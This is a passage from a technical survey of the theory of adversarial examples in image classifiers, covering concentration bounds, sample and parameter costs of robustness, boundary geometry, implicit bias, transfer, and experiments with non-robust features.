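For η = 2L, this is 83%. If L = 1 and a typical picture has length √k, where k is the number of entries in the latent vector, then 2L is a fifth of the picture's length when k = 100 and a fiftieth when k = 10,000.

This theorem and the one by Shafahi and colleagues cover any change of label, so they apply even to a perfect classifier, whose answer changes only where the true class does. In that case the altered picture is not an adversarial example, and the theorem means only that the classes lie close together. Fawzi and colleagues applied the same reasoning to people and concluded that, if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a very long latent vector can describe natural images.

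They also proved that if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the pictures, the probability that a single change of length η alters both answers is at least the bound above minus 2δ. So two accurate classifiers must share some perturbations under these assumptions. But a transfer attack has to find a shared perturbation using only the source model, and the theorem doesn't imply that this will work or that both models will give the same wrong class.

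Their measurements suggest that geometry explains only part of the fragility. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a change of at most 10% of a picture's length alters the answer for a quarter of the pictures. The reported figure was 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so even the robust network was fifty times as fragile as the bound required.

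### Classes that lie far apart

The theorems that assume a classifier makes some errors don't apply to one that makes none, and such a classifier can exist if the classes are well separated. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the separation in four image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of ImageNet's classes. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distance between pictures of different classes, and its last column gives a typical perturbation budget. The distances for the last two collections leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

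| Collection | Between a test and a training picture | Between two training pictures | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair differs by 54 brightness steps in at least one value, while the budget is eight.

Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. It measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest class. Moving an input by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the answer can't change. When classes are separated like this, we therefore can't assume that they crowd together or that a classifier must make errors.

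The proof requires knowing every possible picture in each class, whereas the measurements cover only the pictures in the collections. A new photograph of a cat may well be closer to a training picture of a ship than to any training picture of a cat. Separation is also easy in the L-infinity norm, because two unrelated photographs usually differ a lot in at least one pixel, even if both show cats. And the true class can change at a much smaller distance than the one between natural pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that people no longer assigned to the original class after changes of at most eight steps, whereas the closest natural pair is 54 steps apart.

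### Classes that occupy little volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, removed a different assumption, the limit U on the density of a class. They proved that a classifier can be robust to L2 changes of size ε only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−dε). This holds because shrinking a high-dimensional region by ε removes almost all its volume, and the points where the classifier is robust must lie in what remains. The constant is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class, so the condition is weak if that region is very large.

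Small volume alone does not guarantee robustness, since two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also required that the classes' sets overlap only slightly, even when one of them is expanded by 2ε. A robust classifier then exists, because it can assign each class its own set and the points within ε of it.

Their example uses a single sphere of radius 1. The first class lies within 0.1 of a chosen pole, with distances from the pole spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, so its density rises without limit towards the pole. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the two classes. An attacker who can move a point by at most 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across the cut, and in high dimension almost all of the second class lies near the equator, far from the cut. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues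 gives no guarantee here because the unlimited density makes U infinite.

The word "concentration" has almost opposite implications in these two lines of work. Concentration of measure means that probability is spread so widely within a space that every sizeable part of the space is close to nearly all the rest. For Pal and colleagues, concentration means that a class occupies very little of the space around it. Gilmer's spheres have both properties. Each sphere has no volume in the surrounding space, so a classifier that thresholds the length of the input vector is robust. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so any error set of moderate size is close to nearly all of them.

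Pal and colleagues infer that natural images must be concentrated, in their sense of the word, because people classify them robustly, but they don't measure volume. Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of the regions that networks assign to a class, rather than volume. The proof also gives no general method for finding the robust classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that sphere geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real images may lie near a structured, low-dimensional set.

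### The cost in training data

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two classes of Gaussian points in d dimensions in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The class means are θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, so its entries are about 1 in magnitude. Each coordinate also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4).

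A single training example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error. The learner uses the example as the weight vector w, reversing its sign if it comes from the second class. Each weight is mostly noise, but over d coordinates the small signal in the weights adds up and most of the noise cancels.

An attacker can exploit the noise in the weights by changing each input value by ε. As in any linear classifier, this can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here the shift is about εdσ and the typical score is about d, so the attack succeeds if εσ is larger than about 1. Averaging N examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√N, and the attack fails once N is larger than about ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm, linear or not, needs nearly this many examples. With fewer than a constant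 times ε²√d / log d examples, the algorithm's robust accuracy is on average little better than 50%.

The proof uses a single perturbation for each class, whatever classifier the algorithm produces, so the same perturbation damages all classifiers trained on too little data. This is a simple way for adversarial examples to transfer, and it doesn't require the architectures to be similar.

The result depends strongly on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, similar to MNIST images, where nearly all pixels are black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each value to +1 or −1, the rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough again.

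Photographs follow neither model, so the theorems don't establish how many pictures a robust network needs. The experiments do suggest that networks have had too few training pictures. In 2018 an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 47% of attacked test pictures, about 50 percentage points less than for attacked training pictures. The network that now leads RobustBench had vastly more training pictures and does much better. This is consistent with a benefit from more data, but the network also used far more computing power.

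*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. An algorithm can always learn a perfectly accurate classifier for these tasks, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family.

### The cost in parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness also requires a larger model when the model fits noisy training labels closely. A model is smooth here if its output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves, for some moderate constant L. Fitting N labels generally takes about N parameters, but a smooth fit needs about d times as many, where d is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, that is about 154 million parameters, though the theorem leaves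 constants open and the figure could be much lower if the pictures vary in fewer directions.

The proof uses isoperimetry to show that a smooth function on a concentrated space takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match random noise in the labels. The probability that a given function fits the noise at N points is roughly exp(−Nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent around exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so p must be at least of order Nd/L² for one of them to fit.

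The factor d depends on the assumption that the inputs are concentrated. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a version for arbitrary inputs in a bounded space, in which L is at least of order √(N/p). This bound permits a smooth fit with only about N parameters. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work has extended laws of this kind from squared error to the losses common in classification.

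For real networks, the law gives a minimum size, under assumptions about noise and geometry that nobody has verified for photographs. A network that meets this minimum may still not be smooth, because a large model can fit the same labels with many functions, some smooth and some not, and the law doesn't determine which one training produces.

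## Why training places boundaries too close to the data

Many boundaries can classify the same training pictures correctly, but some pass much closer to the pictures than others. If training tends to produce a close one, networks will be fragile even where a robust classifier exists. Several explanations attribute this tendency to directions in which natural inputs hardly vary, because a boundary can tilt along such a direction and still classify almost every natural input correctly.

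### A boundary that leans

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The horizontal one is close to −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the vertical one is almost exactly 0 for every input. A vertical boundary through the origin separates the classes and lies about 1 away from a typical input. A boundary through the origin tilted only 9° from horizontal also separates them, because all the inputs lie near the horizontal axis, but it is only 0.16 from a typical input. The shortest path across it is almost vertical, so an attacker mainly changes the vertical coordinate, which has nothing to do with the class.

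In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) calculated what fraction of inputs change class under such a tilt. Their inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 horizontally and one millionth vertically. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° away from upright changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of inputs, but brings the boundary about six times closer to the data. If the inputs don't vary vertically at all, the boundary can come arbitrarily close to them without changing any of their predicted classes.

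They attribute the tilting of boundaries during training to overfitting. They made pictures of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine, a linear method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap to the training points. It learned to ignore the left half, so a picture could cross its boundary only if the right half was turned grey. Next they replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise. With suitable regularisation, the weights stayed within 3° of those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each picture to the class with the nearer average. Without regularisation, the weights turned by 87° to fit every noise picture, and barely visible changes to pictures were enough to change how the machine classified them. Its boundary kept the widest possible gap to the nearest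 training points, but the average picture lay very close to it.

Handwritten 3s and 7s gave a similar result. As regularisation weakened, the angle between the two sets of weights grew from 4° to 83°, and accuracy on new digits was highest at an angle between these two. The boundary never tilted along directions in which the training digits do not vary at all, because tilting there can't improve the fit to the training data.

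A fragile boundary can still be accurate on natural data. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, a standard preparation called whitening, and trained the same linear method on the result. The classifier misread 1.5% of new digits, but changing the original pixels by about 10⁻¹⁸ could flip its answer. Whitening had magnified directions with almost no variance, some of which contained only rounding errors.

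Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting, but they tested only linear classifiers. An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues counts against this as a general explanation. They trained a large network to distinguish two concentric spheres, and it was vulnerable to adversarial examples even though it saw each training point only once and a sphere has no low-variance direction in which the boundary could tilt.

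### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, applied a similar idea to the curved boundaries of neural networks and described how training might produce them. They treat natural images as a thin sheet, the data manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible images. In their simplest illustration, the sheet is a flat square halfway up a cube, with red and blue clusters on it in a chessboard pattern. In their experiment, the trained network's boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between them.

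"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" proposes that training goes through two phases. In the first, called clinging, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the whole low-dimensional sheet on which the data lie. Each misclassified example pulls the boundary towards itself, and most of that movement is at right angles to the sheet because most directions are. In the second and usually slower phase, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. A network whose output changes steeply as an input moves off the sheet needs only very shallow dimples, so it can fit the labels without bending its boundary sharply.

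This view explains two properties of adversarial perturbations. They are tiny because the boundary runs just above or below every natural image and the network's output changes steeply in that direction. They don't resemble the wrong class because they point away from the sheet, while real images of that class lie far away along it. A random unit vector perpendicular to the sheet spreads its length over all n pixel values, so it changes each by only about 1/√n, which looks like faint noise.

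Perturbations also look noisy for a simpler reason. Shamir and colleagues point out that attacks with an L-infinity budget change every pixel by the same amount, regardless of how much it matters, and so fill the background with noise. Perturbations measured by the L2 norm instead follow the outline of the object.

The evidence for the two phases is strongest in two and three dimensions, where the boundary could be plotted as it moved. In a ResNet-50 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. But the distance was already small before training, as expected from the theorems about random weights, so this experiment only weakly supports the claim that training moves the boundary closer to the data.

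### Attacks on and off the manifold

To test the model on real pictures, Shamir and colleagues needed to know which directions lie along the sheet. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture to a short list of k numbers and then reconstructs it. Changing these numbers slightly, one at a time, moves the reconstruction in k directions, which they took as the directions of the sheet near that picture. They could then split any perturbation into a part along the sheet (on-manifold) and a part pointing off it (off-manifold).

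The on-manifold part was small but often meaningful. When an attack made the network classify an 8 as a 2, this part darkened the segments that close the loops of the 8. When another made it classify an airplane as a ship, this part turned the grass blue, like the sea. The off-manifold part looked like noise and accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. The researchers also ran PGD with every step confined to the manifold or kept off it. The table compares the results with √(n/k), the ratio we would expect if the perturbation pointed in a random direction.

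| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (n) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Manifold dimensions (k) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of a random change ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| The same ratio for PGD perturbations | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Share of the attack's effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance of on-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | 364% | 623% | 570% |
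| Distance of off-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | 103% | 101% | 102% |

Forbidding movement along the manifold barely lengthens the attack, while forbidding movement off it makes the attack about four to six times longer. This fits the model, but a network whose gradient pointed in a random direction would give a similar result. Perturbations were closer to perpendicular to the manifold than chance predicts only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they were much further from perpendicular than chance predicts. The distances add little independent evidence, because in a nearly linear network, confining the attack to the manifold multiplies its length by the ratio of the gradient's length to that of its on-manifold part. The measured increase in attack length is close to the measured ratio.

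A gradient in a random direction would still be a striking result for a trained network, because everything the network has learned about natural images concerns differences along the manifold. But the measurements do not establish that training makes the gradient point off the manifold more than a random direction would.

The autoencoder also locates the manifold only roughly. For CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance between a picture and its reconstruction was 7.88, while an off-manifold attack succeeded at a distance of 0.305. The directions therefore came from a point about 26 times as far from the picture as the adversarial example, where the manifold may have a different slope. Gilmer's spheres experiment is a separate problem for the model, because every error in it lay on the manifold.

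In this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples in the boundary rather than flattening them, because the boundary now has to pass beyond the attacked pictures as well. As the distance to the boundary off the manifold grows, the shortest path across it includes more movement along the manifold, so perturbations begin to resemble the wrong class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had explained the same change by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions of low variance. Both explanations predict more recognisable perturbations, so we can't tell which is right from how the perturbations look.

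Shamir and colleagues also give a geometric interpretation of an experiment in which networks learn from mislabelled adversarial examples. They say transfer is the main problem their model leaves open, and hope the shared shape of the image manifold will help solve it.

### Weights that training never changes

The dimpled manifold model says that a steep slope off the manifold helps training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a setting in which such a slope needs no benefit to explain it, because it is left over from the random initial weights. Their network has d inputs and m hidden ReLU units:

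N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0), summed over the m units

Each output weight uᵢ is set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m. Training changes only the weights wᵢ, whose entries start as Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/d. All the data lie in a linear subspace P, the flat equivalent of the data manifold, and q is the number of dimensions perpendicular to P.

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes unit i as follows:

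wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · uᵢ · Σ gⱼxⱼ, summed over the training inputs xⱼ for which unit i is active

Here gⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on xⱼ. Whatever the value of gⱼ, the change to wᵢ is a sum of multiples of training inputs, which all lie in P, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P never changes. That part also doesn't affect the network's output on any training input, so the loss doesn't depend on it.

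At a test input in P, the network's slope in the directions off P is the sum of the leftover parts of the active units, each multiplied by its uᵢ. These parts are random and independent of what the network has learned, so their squared lengths add up. If a share s of the units is active, the slope is about

√(s · q/d)

If the CIFAR-10 pictures lay in a flat subspace of 128 dimensions and half of the units were active, the slope would be about 0.69. An input with an output of 1 would change class after a step of about 1.4, assuming few units switch on or off along the way. For inputs scaled to length √3,072 ≈ 55, that step is less than 3% of the input's length.

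By the same reasoning, smaller initial weights would help. If they are ten times smaller, so are the leftover parts, but training can still increase the weights within P as far as the task requires. For a given output, the attacker then has to move about ten times as far off the subspace.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces the leftover parts because no training input pushes them back up. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, t steps multiply these parts by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and 78,000 steps, they shrink about fiftyfold. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001 for 12,000 steps, which would remove only about 1%.

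How much of this applies to real pictures depends on how many directions the data don't vary in. In Tanay and Griffin's set of 3s and 7s, about 145 of the 784 directions contained no variation. Photographs vary at least slightly in far more directions, and training does change the weights in those directions. If a network trained with strong weight decay is still fragile, the cause is more likely to be a direction in which natural images vary a little.

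The leftover weights can't explain transfer any better than untrained networks can, because separate random initial weights give unrelated slopes off the subspace.

### What gradient descent prefers

Among the many networks that fit the same training data, gradient descent favours some even when nothing in the loss asks for it. Researchers call this preference its implicit bias. The best-understood case is gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, as Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, explain. Suppose that a two-layer ReLU network has two classes labelled yᵢ = +1 and −1, and that its loss has become low enough for every training input to be on the correct side. The weights θ then grow without limit, and their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

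minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input

Gradient flow tends towards networks that produce a large output margin with small weights. Robustness depends on the distance from the inputs to the decision boundary, and a large output margin doesn't guarantee that this distance is large.

The first-order conditions also require each unit's weights to be a weighted sum of the training inputs for which the unit is active. If the data form clusters and a unit responds to many of them, its weights are a kind of average over those clusters.

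A small example shows why such averages are fragile. Suppose the data form k clusters in d dimensions, half in each of two classes, and the cluster centres are orthogonal and have length √d. A network can separate the classes with one unit per class, whose weights are the sum of that class's centres divided by d. Its output is the first unit's value minus the second's, which is +1 at every centre in the first class and −1 at every centre in the second. An attacker takes a centre, subtracts 1/k of every centre in its own class and adds 1/k of every centre in the other. The unit for the centre's own class falls from 1 to ½ and the other unit rises from 0 to ½, so the output becomes 0. The perturbation has length √(d/k), so it shrinks relative to the input as k grows.

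A robust network exists for the same data. It has one unit per cluster, and each unit responds only when the input is more than halfway to its cluster's centre. No change to the input shorter than √d/2 can switch off the correct unit or switch on a wrong one, however many clusters there are. With 100 clusters, this network tolerates changes five times as long as the fragile network does. But its thresholds need large weights. For d = 3,072, with both layers scaled to minimise the sum of squared weights, that sum is about 200, compared with 0.5 for the fragile network. A preference for small weights therefore favours the fragile network.

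Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that gradient flow can reach fragile networks on data for which robust networks exist. Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the analysis to clustered data in 2023, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. The fragility in these settings comes from which solution training reaches, since training fits the data and robust solutions exist.

### Settings where training finds robust networks

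The preference can also make networks more robust. Smorodinsky and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds networks with certified robustness to changes of constant size. The proof covers shallow networks trained on clustered data with a polynomial ReLU, a unit that raises its positive values to a power. The cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so a constant size is comparable to the distance between clusters.

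The example with 100 clusters shows how raising each unit's value to a power can help. Suppose that each cluster has its own unit, without a threshold, and the attacker adds 2% of each of the 50 centres in the other class. With ordinary ReLUs, these additions lower the output by 50 × 0.02 = 1, to zero. If the units square their values, the output falls by only 50 × 0.0004 = 0.02, and no change shorter than half the distance between two centres can flip the answer. Training must also keep the clusters in separate units, because a network with one unit per class is as fragile with squares as without them.

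Gradient flow takes unlimited time, and Smorodinsky and colleagues asked how quickly ordinary gradient descent gets to a robust solution. They chose the smallest case they could, with two training points at −1 and +1 on a line and the network

N(x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0)

The most robust boundary is at 0, at a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient flow and gradient descent both provably approach it once the loss is below 0.5. But for gradient descent with a fixed small step size, the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. This holds for all initial weights except a set with zero probability.

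The reason is another trace of the initial weights. After enough steps each unit responds to only one of the two points, and the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only as ln t, because the exponential loss shrinks the updates as the network becomes more confident. If both biases start at zero, the boundary starts at the best position, but unequal initial weights then move it away, and it returns very slowly.

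Of 10,000 simulated runs with standard random weights, 2,368 learned to classify both points. The theory implies that the numerator settles at 1 or more in about 10% of these successful runs. In those runs, the denominator must reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps because the denominator grows logarithmically.

But a denominator of 10 brings the same boundary within 0.1, and training gets there in a feasible number of steps. The theorem shows that gradient descent can't perfect the margin quickly, but it doesn't show that gradient descent leaves this network badly fragile. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics can arise in a part of them. Their proof covers only two units and two points.

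### A manifold account of transfer

If networks are fragile because their boundaries follow the data manifold, then networks trained on similar data may share that fragility. Chen and Liu (2023) formalize this idea and prove theorems about it in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They assume that natural data lie on a smooth manifold M, that the two classes A and B are at least 2λ apart, that the attacker's budget δ is at most λ, and that the target model makes no errors on natural data.

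Their strongest assumption is about the form of the models. Each is a product of two functions, f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x), and the sign of f gives the class. The first factor captures which inputs belong to which class:

f_b(x) = (dist(x, B′) − dist(x, A′)) / (dist(x, B′) + dist(x, A′))

Here A′ and B′ are the sets that the model has learned to treat as the two classes, also at least 2λ apart. They may be wrong. The second factor captures the shape of the data:

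φ(x) = (r − dist(x, M)) / (r + dist(x, M))

It equals 1 on the manifold. At distances greater than r from the manifold, where r < δ, it becomes negative and the model's prediction flips.

The main theorem concerns a source and a target with the same φ. At any natural input x that belongs to the source's A′ or B′, every adversarial example for the source also fools the target. The proof takes three steps:

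- The source's f_b can't change sign within the budget, because A′ and B′ are too far apart.
- An adversarial example for the source must therefore have changed the sign of φ.
- The target has the same φ, and its own f_b can't change sign within the budget either, so its answer also flips.

This argument holds even if the source model misclassifies x. Chen and Liu use it to explain why attacks built on inaccurate models still transferred in earlier experiments.

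A second result shows how much transfer depends on the shared φ. Here each model has a different second factor, built around the region directly above and below its learned classes. If x belongs to the source model's learned classes, and every point on the manifold within the perturbation budget of x belongs to the natural data, then no adversarial example for the source transfers.

A third theorem addresses the limited success of transfer attacks. If the manifold bends gently on the scale of r, every natural input has an off-manifold adversarial example. Where the manifold folds tightly, moving an input away from one part may bring it close to another. The input may then never get further than r from the whole manifold, in which case it has no off-manifold adversarial example.

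These theorems explain transfer only as far as real networks resemble the assumed product. Chen and Liu show that ReLU networks can approximate this product, but the transfer result is weaker for the approximations. For an approximation error of 0.1, they prove only that the target's output before the attack multiplied by its output after the attack is at most about 0.26. This bound would have to be negative to guarantee that the output changes sign, so the attack may only lower the target's confidence.

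They also prove that for any accurate classifier, some model of their form has an adversarial example close to each of the classifier's adversarial examples. However, they construct the model's second factor from that classifier's errors. Two classifiers may therefore need different second factors, but the transfer theorem requires them to share one.

A more basic problem is that the shared φ depends only on distance from the manifold. Random noise lies almost entirely off a low-dimensional manifold, so noise with a norm equal to the perturbation budget would usually change the model's answer too. Real networks tolerate much larger noise, as the digit experiments of 2013 showed. In an accurate theory, the networks would have to share particular sensitive directions, which this theory does not identify.

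In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea of a common manifold on real image classifiers. They extracted the features that five ImageNet-trained networks compute for three other image collections. For each pair of networks, they reduced one network's features to a low-dimensional map, projected the other's onto it, and measured how much the two sets of points overlapped. They then built attacks on one network with the fast gradient sign method and tried them on the other.

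Transfer was more successful between networks whose features overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.56. If this is an ordinary correlation coefficient, overlap accounts for about a third of the variation in success. The experiment compared the features that networks compute for natural pictures, but Chen and Liu's theorem concerns how networks respond to inputs off the manifold. Two networks could represent every natural picture alike and still be sensitive to different changes to it.

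## The mislabelled training set that still teaches

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that standard attacks often add faint patterns that also occur in natural pictures of the wrong class, and that networks respond to these patterns because they help to predict the label. Several of the accounts above imply instead that the perturbation is unrelated to the class it makes a network predict, and follows a leftover of the initial weights or a direction in which natural pictures hardly vary. Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence is a training set in which every label looks wrong, but from which a new network still learns to classify ordinary photographs.

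### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues stated their definitions for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over natural pictures is at least some ρ > 0, so that its sign tends to match the label.
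- It is robustly useful if the average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] is at least some γ > 0, so that it still tends to match the label after the worst change within the budget.

A useful feature is non-robust if this worst-case average is below zero, which means an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose we have two classes of CIFAR-10-sized pictures. A fixed pattern raises or lowers each of the 3,072 values by two brightness steps in one class and does the reverse in the other. The rest of the picture acts as independent noise with a standard deviation of 25 steps per value, so no single value reveals the class. If we add up all the values, each multiplied by the pattern's sign at that position, the signal is 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 steps, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 25 × √3,072 ≈ 1,386. The sign of the sum gives the wrong class for about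 one picture in 200,000, and the feature's usefulness is 0.98. An attacker who may change each value by eight steps can turn the signal from +2 steps per value to −6, which lowers the usefulness to −2.9.

Average brightness is a robust feature in the earlier task of telling dark pictures from bright ones. The same attack only reduces its usefulness from 1 to 0.87.

Ordinary training rewards a feature for its usefulness alone, so a network picks up fragile patterns as readily as sturdy ones. Ilyas and colleagues worked out what it costs to give up the fragile ones in a model with Gaussian inputs. The classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, so it gives high weight to directions with little variation. Adversarial training with an L2 budget learns the same means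 but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. (The formula holds for budgets below some limit, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem.)

Suppose two classes differ in two independent coordinates, the first with means ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second with means ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second coordinate predicts the class better, but a much smaller change can reverse it. Standard training gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 40. The resulting classifier is 98.7% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.125 from each class mean. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become nearly equal, the distance grows to 0.77, and accuracy falls to 86%.

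Robustness doesn't always lower accuracy like this. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task where a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though training with standard losses still produces one that is accurate but fragile.

### A training set built from a robust network's features

To test how much fragility depends on the data, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training pictures but kept the training method. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer computes the features it uses to choose a class. For each training picture x with label y, they picked another training picture at random and altered it by gradient descent until its values in that layer nearly matched those of x. They then labelled the altered picture y and added it to a new training set. Features that the adversarially trained network does not use should keep roughly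 the values they had in the random starting picture, which was chosen independently of y.

As a control, they built a second set in the same way from a standard network. They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under attacks with two L2 budgets.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
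|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, set built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, set built from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the set, so the pictures don't simply encode one network's weights. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used this as a counterexample to any claim that a standard part of training, such as the architecture or stochastic gradient descent, produces fragility regardless of the dataset.

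The inherited robustness is modest and nearly disappears at larger budgets. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the robust set and trained a network on it. Its robust accuracy was 42.2% at an L-infinity budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at the usual 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for their adversarially trained network. They then repeated the construction, starting from the network that had learned from the robust set. The new pictures looked like those built from a standard network, which suggests that ordinary training had again produced a network that relied on fragile features.

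*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a hypothesis that would explain why. A standard network's non-robust features may respond to small patterns that usually appear together with larger, recognisable ones. If so, a picture that contains the large pattern usually contains the small one too, and ordinary training doesn't stop a network from using the small one. The robust set therefore shows that the data affect robustness, but it doesn't isolate the robust features as cleanly as its name implies.

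### The two relabelled sets

The better-known experiment does the opposite and makes the visible content of each picture useless or misleading as a guide to its label.

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that always picks the next class in the list. Under the fixed rule, every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
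3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict the target. The L2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, or about two brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly.
4. Store the altered picture with the target as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored pictures alone, then test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

To a person, the stored pictures look like the originals with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues reported these test accuracies:

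| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline is harder to set for Restricted ImageNet because its nine groups are very unequal in size. Dogs account for 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes, so if every class contributes equally, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither relabelled set would teach a network to do that. Random targets make all nine labels equally common, and the fixed rule gives the label "dog" to altered pictures from another group, which makes up at most about a tenth of the set.

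The fixed rule gives the stronger evidence. A network could fit that training set by learning to call cat shapes "deer", and would then get almost every clean test picture wrong. Instead, the CIFAR-10 network gave the true class for 43.7% of clean pictures and the next class for only 16.2%, so it relied more on the faint perturbations than on the visible objects. The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. A network trained on the resulting pictures gave the true class for 5.8% of clean pictures and the next class for 65.5%.

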